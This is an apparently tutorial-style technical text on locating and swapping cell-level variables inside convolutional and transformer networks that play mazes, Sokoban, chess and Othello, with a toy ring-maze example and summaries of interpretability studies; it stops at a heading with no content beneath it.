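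If a tester had read the output of the first two networks late enough, the swap would have seemed to have no effect, even though it replaced the network's entire working state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if it ends in the same behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they run the network on several inputs, exchange the final states between inputs, run it again from those states, and calculate the cosine similarity between the new and old final states. One maze network scored 1.00 and was 100% accurate, while another scored 0.32 and was 87% accurate. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the higher-scoring network stayed at 100% accuracy and the other fell to 0%.

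Recovery doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, since any path-independent process will recover. One of the networks from Bansal and colleagues may not use a value map. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that its output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks any cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the route remains. Every cell in the ring has two open neighbours, so this algorithm would block nothing and return the whole loop. The network also kept loops in its answers.

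The ring would also be a poor test of that network because the network was trained on mazes that had no loops and whose starting cells had only one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starting cells with more open neighbours, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. A tester should check that a network solves the unaltered base and source mazes before interpreting any swap between them.

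Some networks don't rebuild what a tester removes. In the Sokoban network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* set the stored values of the 59 channels that carry the plan to zero and recomputed them from the previous observation alone. The share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the other 37 channels were treated the same way. The network evidently depends on plans carried over from earlier steps, which it can't reconstruct from one observation.

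### Stating when the swap and the reading happen

One way to deal with repair is to repeat the edit. If the tester holds cell 7 at 1 during every sweep, the ring's map settles at 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 and the move stays "down" indefinitely. The held value acts like a second goal one step beyond cell 7. Holding the value can show that the network uses it, but unlike a single swap, it can't test how the network updates cell 7, because it overrides that update at every sweep.

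Researchers studying other networks have repeated their edits for the same reason. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) changed one tile of the board that a transformer represents while predicting legal moves in Othello. Later layers could still draw on information about the old board and partly reversed the edit, so the researchers repeated it at each layer up to the last.

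Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered a Sokoban agent away from a short route and onto a longer one. They repeated the edits discouraging the short route at every move, but stopped the edit pointing along the long route once the agent had used the square it applied to. When they edited the last layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%. The edits added directions found by a probe, not values from a source run, so these percentages aren't interchange accuracies.

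Even without a swap, the result can depend on the iteration at which the tester reads the output. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) shows a maze network whose output is correct at its seventh iteration but has a few wrong pixels by the ninth. In *NeuralSolver* (2024), the predicted move becomes correct only once the internal state around the player has stopped changing. Knutson and colleagues found mazes that a network solved correctly while its internal state kept alternating between two points. Copying activations from an even iteration into an odd one could therefore introduce a difference unrelated to the maze. The tester should report the iterations at which they copied the activations, inserted them and read the output, and should compare the result with the output of an unswapped base run at the same iteration as the reading.

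### A false mark in breadth-first search

In breadth-first search, a foreign value can have a lasting effect because the algorithm never revisits cells it has marked. The search starts from the goal at cell 3. The first round marks cells 2 and 4, which become the frontier, the second marks 1 and 5, and the third marks 0 and 6. The search reaches the traveller at cell 0 from cell 1, at distance 3, so the traveller steps right.

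Suppose the tester marks cell 1 as visited after the first round but leaves the frontier alone. The mark can come from a source with its goal at cell 2, where the first round does reach cell 1. In the second round of the base run, the search finds nothing new beyond cell 2 because cell 1 is already marked. Cell 1 never joins the frontier, so the search never expands it, and the false mark acts as a wall. The search can only continue the other way, through cells 5, 6 and 7. It reaches cell 0 in the fifth round, so the distance is 5 instead of 3, and the traveller steps down.

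This is a strong prediction because the traveller steps right in both the base and the source. Copying the source's goal or its finished decision would leave the move at "right", so neither could explain a step down.

The prediction depends on treating the frontier as a separate variable. If the tester also adds cell 1 to the frontier, the search reaches cell 0 from cell 1 in the next round, at distance 2, and the move stays "right". The same happens with the visited set obtained from value iteration, which has no frontier, so cell 0 gets a mark as soon as any neighbour has one. The tester must also make the swap before the second round, because after that cell 1 already has its own mark and copying one in changes nothing.

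### A network that stores only the goal

A third kind of network has no map. It stores only a label for the goal cell and uses it to look up the move, which is right for goals 1 to 3 and down for goals 5 to 7. (Goal 4 is equally far in both directions, and with goal 0 the traveller has already arrived.) Copying the label "6" into the base run makes the traveller step down, just as copying the whole map would.

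The table compares this network with two others, one that only reads a finished map and one that is still updating its map. It assumes the copied label stays in place.

| Swap and time of reading | Map only read | Map still updating | Goal label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, at once | down | down | down |
| Whole map, after one sweep | down | down | down |
| Whole map, after three sweeps | down | right | down |
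| Cell 7, at once | down | down | no such cell variable |
| Cell 7, after one sweep | down | right | no such cell variable |
| Cell 6, after one sweep | right | down | no such cell variable |

If the tester reads the move immediately after the swap, the network with the label passes every whole-map swap between these mazes, no matter how many source goals the tester uses. With the walls fixed, the whole-map variable has only eight possible values, one finished map for each goal, so a decoder can translate the label into the full list of eight distances. But the network has no separate entry for cell 7 that a tester could change while leaving the others alone.

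Such a label can still look like a map. Suppose the network stores it in eight neurons, one per cell, and switches on only the neuron for the goal cell. The base and source then differ only at cells 3 and 6, so copying the neuron for cell 7 changes nothing and the traveller still steps right, whereas a value map predicts "down".

The maze network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* is the nearest real case. Eleven of its channels, each a 16 × 16 array, track the position of the goal. Across 200 mazes, replacing these channels with those from a maze with the goal in a different place changed the most likely move at a chosen junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the goal was in the same place. Swapping even a perfect goal label would not change the move every time, because different goals often require the same step. The 11% is weak evidence that the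 channels also carry something besides the goal's position. The experiment counted any change of move without checking whether the new move matched a prediction, so it can't show whether the channels work as a label or as part of a map.

Changing the source's walls can separate the two. Both mazes have the goal at cell 3, but the source also has a wall at cell 2. The only route from the goal to cell 1 in the source runs through cells 4, 5, 6, 7 and 0, so cell 7 is at distance 4, cell 0 at 5 and cell 1 at 6. The source's traveller is on cell 0, where it steps down, and the base's traveller is on cell 1, where it steps right. After a whole-map swap, the base's traveller has a 5 to its left and no finite value to its right, so it should step left. A copied goal label would still send it right, and a copied decision would send it down into the central wall.

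## Finding the cells in a convolutional network

All the predictions for the eight-cell maze assume that the tester knows which activations hold the value for cell 7, but in a trained network the tester has to find them. Finding them is easier in a convolutional network than in most others, because its activations form a grid that often has the same layout as the board.

### Why convolution suggests where to look

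A convolutional layer computes each new activation from a small patch of old ones. In a layer with 3 × 3 kernels, output channel *k* at position *p* gets the value

new<sub>*k*</sub>(*p*) = *f*(*b<sub>k</sub>* + Σ *W<sub>kj</sub>*(*δ*) · old<sub>*j*</sub>(*p* + *δ*)),

where the sum runs over all input channels *j* and the nine offsets *δ* in the patch. *W* and *b* are learned numbers and *f* is a fixed function. The weights depend on the offset but not on the position, so the layer applies the same rule everywhere. A sweep of value iteration does the same when it updates each cell from its neighbours.

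If such a network stores one cell's distance in a particular channel, it probably stores the other cells' distances in that channel too, each at its own position. The distance could also lie along a direction that mixes several channels, and the direction would then probably be the same at every position. This gives the tester three kinds of activations to consider:

| Activations | What they could carry | What a swap might move by accident |
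|---|---|---|
| All channels at one position | Everything stored about one cell | Marks for walls, the goal or the traveller |
| One channel at all positions | The whole map | Other quantities that share the channel |
| One shared direction at each position | One quantity, separately for each cell | Other quantities that overlap with the direction |

To swap a shared direction at position *p*, the tester changes only the part of the base's activations that lies along that direction. If **a** and **b** are the lists of channel values at *p* in the base and the source, and **v** is the shared direction with length 1, the new list is **a** + ((**b** − **a**) · **v**) **v**. When **v** points along a single channel, this copies that channel's value from the source to the base and leaves the other channels unchanged.

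Using the same direction at every position also makes a learned alignment more believable. An 8 × 8 board with 32 channels has 2,048 activations in a layer, and a free rotation of all of them has about 2.1 million adjustable angles. A rotation of the 32 channels that is the same at every position has 496, so it is much less likely to produce an alignment by accident.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

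The best-studied example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) network is a 2019 design that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner. The version most researchers study has three convolutional recurrent layers, each with 32 channels and 3 × 3 kernels. For every move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each pass is called a tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Non-convolutional layers then pick the move.

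Each recurrent layer carries two arrays from tick to tick. One is the hidden state, which it passes to other layers, and the other is an internal memory. (The usual name for the memory is "cell state", which has nothing to do with the cells of a grid.)

Bush and colleagues trained a network that receives an 8 × 8 board, with each cell labelled as one of seven types. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released a different network, with 1.29 million parameters, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. This second network's input is a 10 × 10 image with one pixel per cell, and the outer ring is always wall. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* analyses the second network.

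### Probes with narrow and wide inputs

Bush and colleagues expected their network to store its plan cell by cell, at the matching positions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each cell, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible outputs are up, down, left, right and never.

A 1 × 1 probe received the 32 memory values at the cell's own position, and a 3 × 3 probe received all 288 values in the patch around it. For comparison, the researchers trained the same two kinds of probe on the raw board.

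The correct answer for most cells is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and rarely gives that answer wrongly. Averaged over the five answers, the scores were:

| Input to the probe | Agent moves, 1 × 1 | Agent moves, 3 × 3 | Box pushes, 1 × 1 | Box pushes, 3 × 3 |
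|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The wider patch raised the raw-board scores by about 0.25 but the network's scores by at most 0.08. Probes with 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 patches also added little. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each cell's planned moves at that cell's position instead of spreading them over several positions.

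The conclusion is plausible, but the small gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of 0.85 can rise by at most 0.15. For agent moves in layer 3, the wider patch closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score, about the same share as on the raw board. The 1 × 1 scores are more convincing. The 32 numbers at one position give a score of 0.85, whereas the raw contents of the same cell give 0.23.

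A probe can score higher on a wider patch even if the network stores each cell's planned move at a single position, because planned routes are connected and a neighbour's planned move helps the probe guess the cell's own. A high 1 × 1 score also doesn't rule out a second copy of the planned move at a neighbouring position, which a swap of one position would leave in place.

The same researchers also tested whether the plan is a list of upcoming moves. They used probes that read a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1 × 1 probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time, which supports a high-level model with one variable per cell.

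Local storage may appear in only some layers. In a DRC network with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues found clear local storage of agent moves only in layers 8 and 9, and of box pushes only in layers 6 to 8. In a 24-block convolutional network without recurrence, the 1 × 1 probes for box pushes improved until about block 10 and then got worse. The probes for agent moves improved until about block 16 before getting worse.

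In Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent collects food and avoids ghosts, a 1 × 1 probe could predict whether the agent would visit a cell within 16 moves, and a wider patch hardly helped. When the probe also had to predict the direction, a 3 × 3 patch improved its predictions a lot. The researchers could not tell whether the network spreads the direction over adjacent positions or stores only the visits, with the wider probe computing the direction from which neighbours are also on the route. A tester would need a "direction of travel" variable for each cell in the first case and a "visited or not" variable in the second.

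### Channels that hold the plan

A tester can read much of the released network's plan without a probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines all 96 channels of the three hidden states and identifies 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 mark the cells from which a box will move in one particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight select the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

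A box-down channel has a strong activation at each cell from which a box will move down. In some channels, this activation is negative. Copying a value from a source run preserves its sign, but a tester who averages several channels has to flip the signs of those channels first.

The network has three channels for boxes moving up, six for down, five for left and six for right. This redundancy seems to exist partly to speed up planning. A 3 × 3 kernel can move information only one cell at a time, so channels in several layers let a planned route grow by several cells within one game move.

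The other reason is that a box may need to leave the same cell twice, or two boxes may cross it in different directions. Short-term channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will soon cross a cell to the right, and another will cross it downwards much later. The short-term right channel and the long-term down channel are both active at that cell, and the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel there. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later move passes from the long-term down channel to the short-term one.

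A cell variable with a single planned move can't describe this state, so the high-level model needs one slot for the next move and another for a later one. Bush and colleagues' probes test only for the next move, so they can't reveal the second slot even if they score well.

The structure seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. The method found between 28 and 36 box and agent channels in each network, including two to five long-term ones. Its labels for the box and agent channels of the original network matched the hand-made ones with an F1 score of only 73.7%. Channel numbers don't correspond across runs, so a tester has to repeat the search for every network.

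A swap in the released network should include the hidden state, which contains the path channels. Bush and colleagues probed the memory instead. Replacing the memory with its average at the first tick of every move lowered the network's solve rate by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left every level unsolved.

### Shifted channels

In 71 of the released network's 96 channels, a cell's value is not at the same row and column as the cell on the board. Nearly all of these channels are off by one row, one column or both, and one is off by two rows and a column. A fixed shift does not harm the network, because later layers can learn to undo it. The shifts may come from the encoder, which first processes the image, because it uses 4 × 4 kernels and a kernel of even width has no central cell.

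To find the shifts, the researchers predicted each channel's activations by linear regression from 17 features of every cell. Five describe what is there now, such as a box or an empty target, and 12 describe future moves. They repeated the regression with the features shifted by −2 to 2 cells in each direction, which makes 25 combinations, and kept the shift with the smallest error. These are the results for the six box-down channels, for a cell in row *r* and column *c*:

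| Layer and channel | Range of the plan | Position of the cell's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, channel 2 | Short-term | Row *r*, column *c* − 1 |
| Layer 1, channel 14 | Long-term | Row *r*, column *c* |
| Layer 1, channel 20 | Long-term | Row *r* − 1, column *c* |
| Layer 2, channel 14 | Long-term | Row *r*, column *c* − 1 |
| Layer 2, channel 17 | Short-term | Row *r*, column *c* |
| Layer 2, channel 19 | Short-term | Row *r* − 1, column *c* |

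The entry "a box will go down from here" therefore consists of at least six numbers at three positions in two layers, and some of the combined channels may repeat it. A tester who copies all channels at row *r* and column *c* copies only two of these six numbers. The other four numbers copied from that position belong to the cells to the right and below, so the swap changes parts of three cells' plans. If the network then behaves differently from the high-level model, the cause is the alignment.

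The regression can be wrong too. The researchers checked the shifts by eye and judged them all correct, but their notes on individual channels disagree with the regression in a few cases. For channel 14 in layer 2, the notes list an upward shift instead of the regression's leftward one.

Shifts would be harder to detect in a value map than in a map of planned moves. Planned moves occupy few cells, so a misplaced plan fits badly, but the distances in neighbouring cells differ so little that a value map that is off by one cell still fits fairly well. Mazes with many walls would make shifts easier to detect, because a shifted map puts some distances on walls.

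### Information that has already spread

With three layers and three ticks, information can travel nine cells per game move, one cell at a time, which is enough to cross an 8 × 8 board. By the time a tester swaps a cell's value, neighbouring cells may already have used the old value, leaving traces of it elsewhere, as happened in the Othello network.

Information about the board spreads between positions even sooner. In the released network, the encoder applies two 4 × 4 kernels and a recurrent layer then applies a 3 × 3 kernel, which together cover a 9 × 9 window of the board. An activation at one position can therefore reflect a wall or a target several cells away before any planned route has grown. Detecting such a feature with a 1 × 1 probe doesn't show that the network computed it from neighbouring entries.

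The DRC design also has a shortcut that carries information across the board. At every tick, each layer takes the average and the maximum of every channel over all positions and feeds the results back in. In Bush and colleagues' network, the weights for this pooling step differ from position to position, so unlike a convolution, it does not apply the same rule everywhere. If a swap at one corner changes the opposite corner after a single layer, the shortcut must be responsible. To test whether the kernels update the map locally, the tester can hold the pooled values at their base-run values.

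### One value repeated at every position

Some channels have the shape of a map but hold the same number at every position. In the released network, four channels, one for each direction, mark the agent's next move at the agent's position. The network takes the maximum of each channel over the board and writes it to every position of a matching pooled channel. The final layers read the move from these pooled channels.

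These channels hold a single variable for the next move, copied at each of the 100 positions. A 1 × 1 probe for the next move would therefore work at any position, even in a far corner, but that would not mean each cell has its own variable. Swapping one position would change only one copy, so a small effect would be weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. The tester should align such a channel as a whole with one variable for the next move.

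Pooled channels are easy to recognise because their values hardly vary between positions on any one board. The tester must check this at the right tick. For example, one channel in layer 3 helps to mark the agent's position at the first tick of each move, but signals "left" across the whole board at the last tick.

### Grids that don't match the board

Both Sokoban networks keep one position per cell. The top-left playable cell is at row 1, column 1 in the network that receives the 8 × 8 board, but at row 2, column 2 in the network that also receives the ring of walls.

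Many convolutional networks shrink the grid in later layers. If a layer reduces an 8 × 8 board to 4 × 4, each position covers a block of four cells. The layer may keep only the largest of their four values, so the separate entries no longer exist there. Or it may keep all four in different channels at the same position. Separate cell variables are then still possible, but the shared direction depends on whether a cell is in the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right of its block. If a tester assumes one direction for all cells, it would work for only a quarter of them.

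When a maze image uses several pixels per cell, the activation grid can be finer than the maze. The tester then has to copy a whole patch for each cell, because copying one position would leave most of the old value in place. In the maze policy with 16 × 16 channels, the tester also has to work out which cells each position covers.

### Proposing and checking an alignment

The order of the checks matters because an error in an early check can spoil all the later ones. For example, a probe trained on shifted channels may make local storage look spread out.

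1. Compare the size of the activation grid with the board in every layer. Write down which positions cover which cells, including any border.
2. Choose the quantity to look for, such as distance to the goal or next planned move. Decide whether a cell might need more than one slot.
3. For each layer, tick and channel, find the shift that best fits this quantity. Check a few boards by eye, especially ones with many walls.
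4. Set aside channels whose values barely vary over a board, and align them with whole-board variables.
5. Correct the remaining channels for their shifts. Train 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 probes on them and on the raw board, and look for layers where the 1 × 1 probe does well and the wider patch adds little.
6. Train one probe on some of the positions and test it on the others. If it fails there, the network doesn't encode the quantity in the same way everywhere, and the cells need separate decoders.
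7. Collect every channel that carries the quantity, with its shift, into one block per cell. If no single channels stand out, learn one direction or a small subspace that all positions share.
8. Check that the blocks for different cells do not overlap. If two cells share an activation, merge them into one variable or find directions that separate them.
9. Fix the layer, the tick and the array before running any swaps, and test the alignment with interventions on single cells and on groups.

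## Finding the cells in a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, the residual stream, for each one. A single layer can move information from one token to another whose cell is on the far side of the board, which is much further than a 3 × 3 kernel can move it in one step.

The reading takes place in attention heads. In each head, token *i* receives

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* *V* **h**<sub>*j*</sub>,

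where **h**<sub>*j*</sub> is the vector of token *j*, *V* is a learned matrix that selects what to pass on, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight, the share that token *i* takes from token *j*. Each token's weights add up to 1. The network recomputes them for every input, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every board.

### What the input layout suggests

Where to look first depends on how the board enters the network:

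| Input | First alignment to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One token per cell | The cell's own token | Other tokens may already hold copies |
| One token per move | A subspace for each cell, all inside the latest token's vector | The subspaces may overlap |
| A maze written as text | The tokens that name the cell | Several tokens name it, and early ones can't see later text |

With one token per cell, the cell's own token is a sensible place to look for its distance. The cell's contents enter the network there, and they tend to stay because each layer adds its results to the old vector instead of replacing it. But the design doesn't force the network to keep the distance there. In the eight-cell ring, the network could keep cell 7's distance at the token for the central wall, which has no distance of its own.

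Even a correct guess can hold for only some layers. Suppose each cell of the ring has a token, and the traveller's token, at cell 0, reads the distances of cells 1 and 7 in layer 5. Swapping cell 7's vector can change the move only before layer 5. After that, a probe can still read the distance from the vector, but the traveller's token has already read it. A tester who tried only layer 6 would wrongly conclude that the network stores the distance somewhere else or doesn't use it.

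### Square tokens in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence for the one-token-per-cell layout comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares, and every token can read from every other.

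The network scores each possible move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also represents future moves on the squares those moves involve. To test this, they collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a much smaller version does not. Each puzzle has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

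For every puzzle, the researchers made a second board by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. The change had to make the winning move bad in Leela's evaluation while hardly affecting the weaker network's evaluation of it. They then copied the vector of one square at one layer from the changed board (the source) to the original board (the base).

They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they set aside that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, and took the largest drop on each board among the other 61. That drop averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

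The square that matters most changes with depth. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook checkmates on h4. The source board differs at h6. In an early layer, copying h6 has the largest effect, because the difference between the boards has not yet spread. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 matters most. The averages over all puzzles follow the same sequence.

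The contents of h4 are the same on both boards, so any difference carried by the vector copied in layer 10 must have reached h4 from other squares through attention. The token at h4 therefore holds information about more than its own square. It could plausibly store a planned move, but this also means we can't infer what a token's vector contains from the token's name.

Jenner and colleagues also found that attention head 12 in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The attention weight between these two squares is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

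This result depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17%, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the one between the two squares. The head may do something else in those positions.

The researchers also identified 78 of the network's 360 heads whose attention resembles the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked the third move's square from sending information through the heads for the piece that lands there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines. They kept the connection back to the square the piece came from so that the network could still consider the move itself. A maze transformer that runs value iteration would need heads with a similar pattern, in which each cell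 reads from its open neighbours.

### What the patches leave open

The patching experiments show that certain squares matter, but they don't test a full high-level model because they don't compare the network's new move with a predicted one. A fall in the correct move's probability could mean that the network now calculates that the rook on h4 doesn't give checkmate, or that the patch disrupted other information at h4. The small effects at most other squares make general damage unlikely, but they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

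Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works and did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. A stricter test would be to use a source in which a different first move wins, and to predict that move before the swap.

Swaps between arbitrary chess positions also require two adjustments in this network. The input encoding rotates the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, so if Black is to move in the source position, its squares must be rotated to match. Each token's input also includes a code for the squares that a piece could reach from that token's square, and a typed swap would have to avoid copying this code.

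A component called smolgen also complicates matters, because it takes all 64 vectors as input and adds its output to the attention scores. Replacing the vector at h4 can therefore change how strongly g6 attends to a third square, even though the tester has altered neither of them. Swapping a single token can thus affect the whole board one layer later.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the patches to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the effects depend strongly on the pattern of the line. Cruz labels each line by the squares where its moves land, with a new digit for each new square. In a line labelled 11223, for example, the first two moves land on one square, the next two on a second and the fifth on a third. These are the results for three patterns that differ only in their last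 moves:

| Pattern of landing squares | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|
| 11223 | Strong |
| 11234 | Moderate |
| 11233 | Weak |

An average over all five-move lines would hide these differences. An average over all maze cells could also hide differences, for example if a network stores distances at junctions but not along corridors. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for each type of cell.

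The seventh move appears to be near the limit, since a probe decoded its square with low accuracy, though still better than on an untrained network. Probes could also decode where the opponent's moves land, but patching a landing square that only the opponent uses had no significant direct effect. This information may affect the network's choice indirectly or not at all.

Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two first moves that Leela rates about equally. Copying in a new vector at the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. There is no reason to expect general damage to the network to favour that move, so the result suggests that the square supports one particular line. The result is also closer to a high-level prediction than a drop in performance would be, because the shift has a direction. The prediction still doesn't specify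 the size of the shift, and it holds often but not always.

### When the output doesn't follow the look-ahead

A network can compute the right answer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, at each layer, the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 in which Leela still finds the rest of the winning line once it is given the first move.

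The look-ahead seemed to work as usual in these puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and the same attention weight in layer 12 carried information to the first move's square. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves.

Late layers seem to replace bold moves with safer ones. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the vectors in layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a general set of puzzles, the same shift also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The shift may therefore make the network favor attacking moves in general,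 as well as undoing the late layers' switch to safer moves.

A swap can therefore change the look-ahead as the high-level model predicts and still leave the final move unchanged. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows, which works on each token separately, must have removed it. Reading the preferred move after each layer, as well as at the output, can show whether the swap never had the predicted effect or a later step overrode it.

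### One vector for the whole Othello board

When each token represents a move, no token belongs to a particular cell. Othello-GPT, the network whose board Li and colleagues edited, receives only a list of moves and learns to predict the next legal one. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single token such as "C4" can therefore change many cells, and the input never shows the resulting board.

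Each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. To predict the next move, the network has to bring the information it needs about the board into the vector of the latest move. This vector has 512 numbers for 64 cells. Copying the whole vector from another game would replace everything it holds about the board, so to change one cell, the tester has to find the part that represents that cell.

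Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each cell was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of cells in the best layer of the network trained on random legal games. Linear probes never did better than 20.4%. The researchers then used the better probes to edit a cell:

1. Choose a game, a cell and a new state for that cell.
2. Adjust the latest move's vector by small steps until the probe reads the new state.
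3. Repeat the adjustment at every later layer.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the score looks at the network's *N* most likely moves. It adds the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. The test used 1,000 edits that gave boards reachable in a legal game and 1,000 that gave boards no legal game can reach:

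| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Because the score is based on exactly *N* predictions, each illegal move among them takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one illegal move in every 17 cases.

These edits test more than the Leela patches do, because the rules of Othello determine the full set of legal moves after each change. The low error on unreachable boards suggests that the network reads the cells separately, since a network that recognised whole familiar boards would not be expected to handle unreachable ones well. Li and colleagues also changed every cell in turn to see which ones affected a given move. In the network trained on random games, the cells that affected a move were almost always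 those that make it legal.

But these edits, like those to the Sokoban agent, rely on a probe instead of a source run, so they are not interchange interventions. The test also covers only the step from the board to the legal moves. It doesn't show how the network updates the board after each move, and that update would be the counterpart of a sweep.

### Choosing the right variable

The linear probes failed partly because they were trained to read the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. The network predicts moves for both players, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player who moves next. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead. These probes reached 99.5% accuracy in the last three layers, compared with about 75% for probes that read colours.

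Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *t* but can't multiply one by the other, so it can't recover the colour even if both numbers are perfectly readable.

The same distinction affects a swap. If Black is to move in the source and White in the base, copying "mine" from source to base turns a black disc into a white one. The tester can avoid this by using two games with the same player to move, or by using "mine" and "yours" in the high-level model. There is a similar choice in a maze between "steps to the goal" and "closer to the goal than the traveller is", and only one of them may have a simple direction in the network.

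Once each cell has its own direction for each state, an edit can be a simple addition:

new **h** = **h** + *γ* **w**,

where **w** is the probe's direction for the desired state of the cell and *γ* sets the strength. A learned rotation, as in distributed alignment search, could supply directions for real swaps between two games instead.

Hazineh and colleagues used the linear probes for a somewhat different edit. They took two games that differ only in their last move and changed one game's vector at a single layer to represent the other game's board. They then compared the network's predictions with its predictions for the other game. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, the edits had no visible effect on the choice, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

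The network had probably finished reading the board by then, just as the traveller's token in the ring example has already read its neighbours. Results from a one-layer network are another reason not to rely on probes. The network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations, but editing that representation did not control its predictions.

### When one cell's direction changes others

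Directions for different cells can interfere with each other. If the directions for two cells have length 1 and an angle *θ* between them, adding *γ* along the first changes the reading along the second by *γ* cos *θ*, so they interfere unless they are at right angles.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a possible case. The networks read chess games as text, one character at a time, so a single move takes several tokens. A linear probe could identify the contents of 99.6% of squares in the larger network. Karvonen then subtracted the direction for a piece that the network was about to move. This edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited share was low because the network often output a move for the missing piece.

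In the example shown, removing the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns harder to distinguish in the board state read by the probe. Each chess square has 13 possible states, so the probes use 64 × 13 = 832 directions, which can't all be at right angles in a space of 512 dimensions. Othello needs only 64 × 3 = 192 directions, which could be, although training may not arrange them that way. A tester can measure the angles before any swap and check afterwards that the outputs of the probes for the other cells haven't changed.

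### What the 2026 work adds

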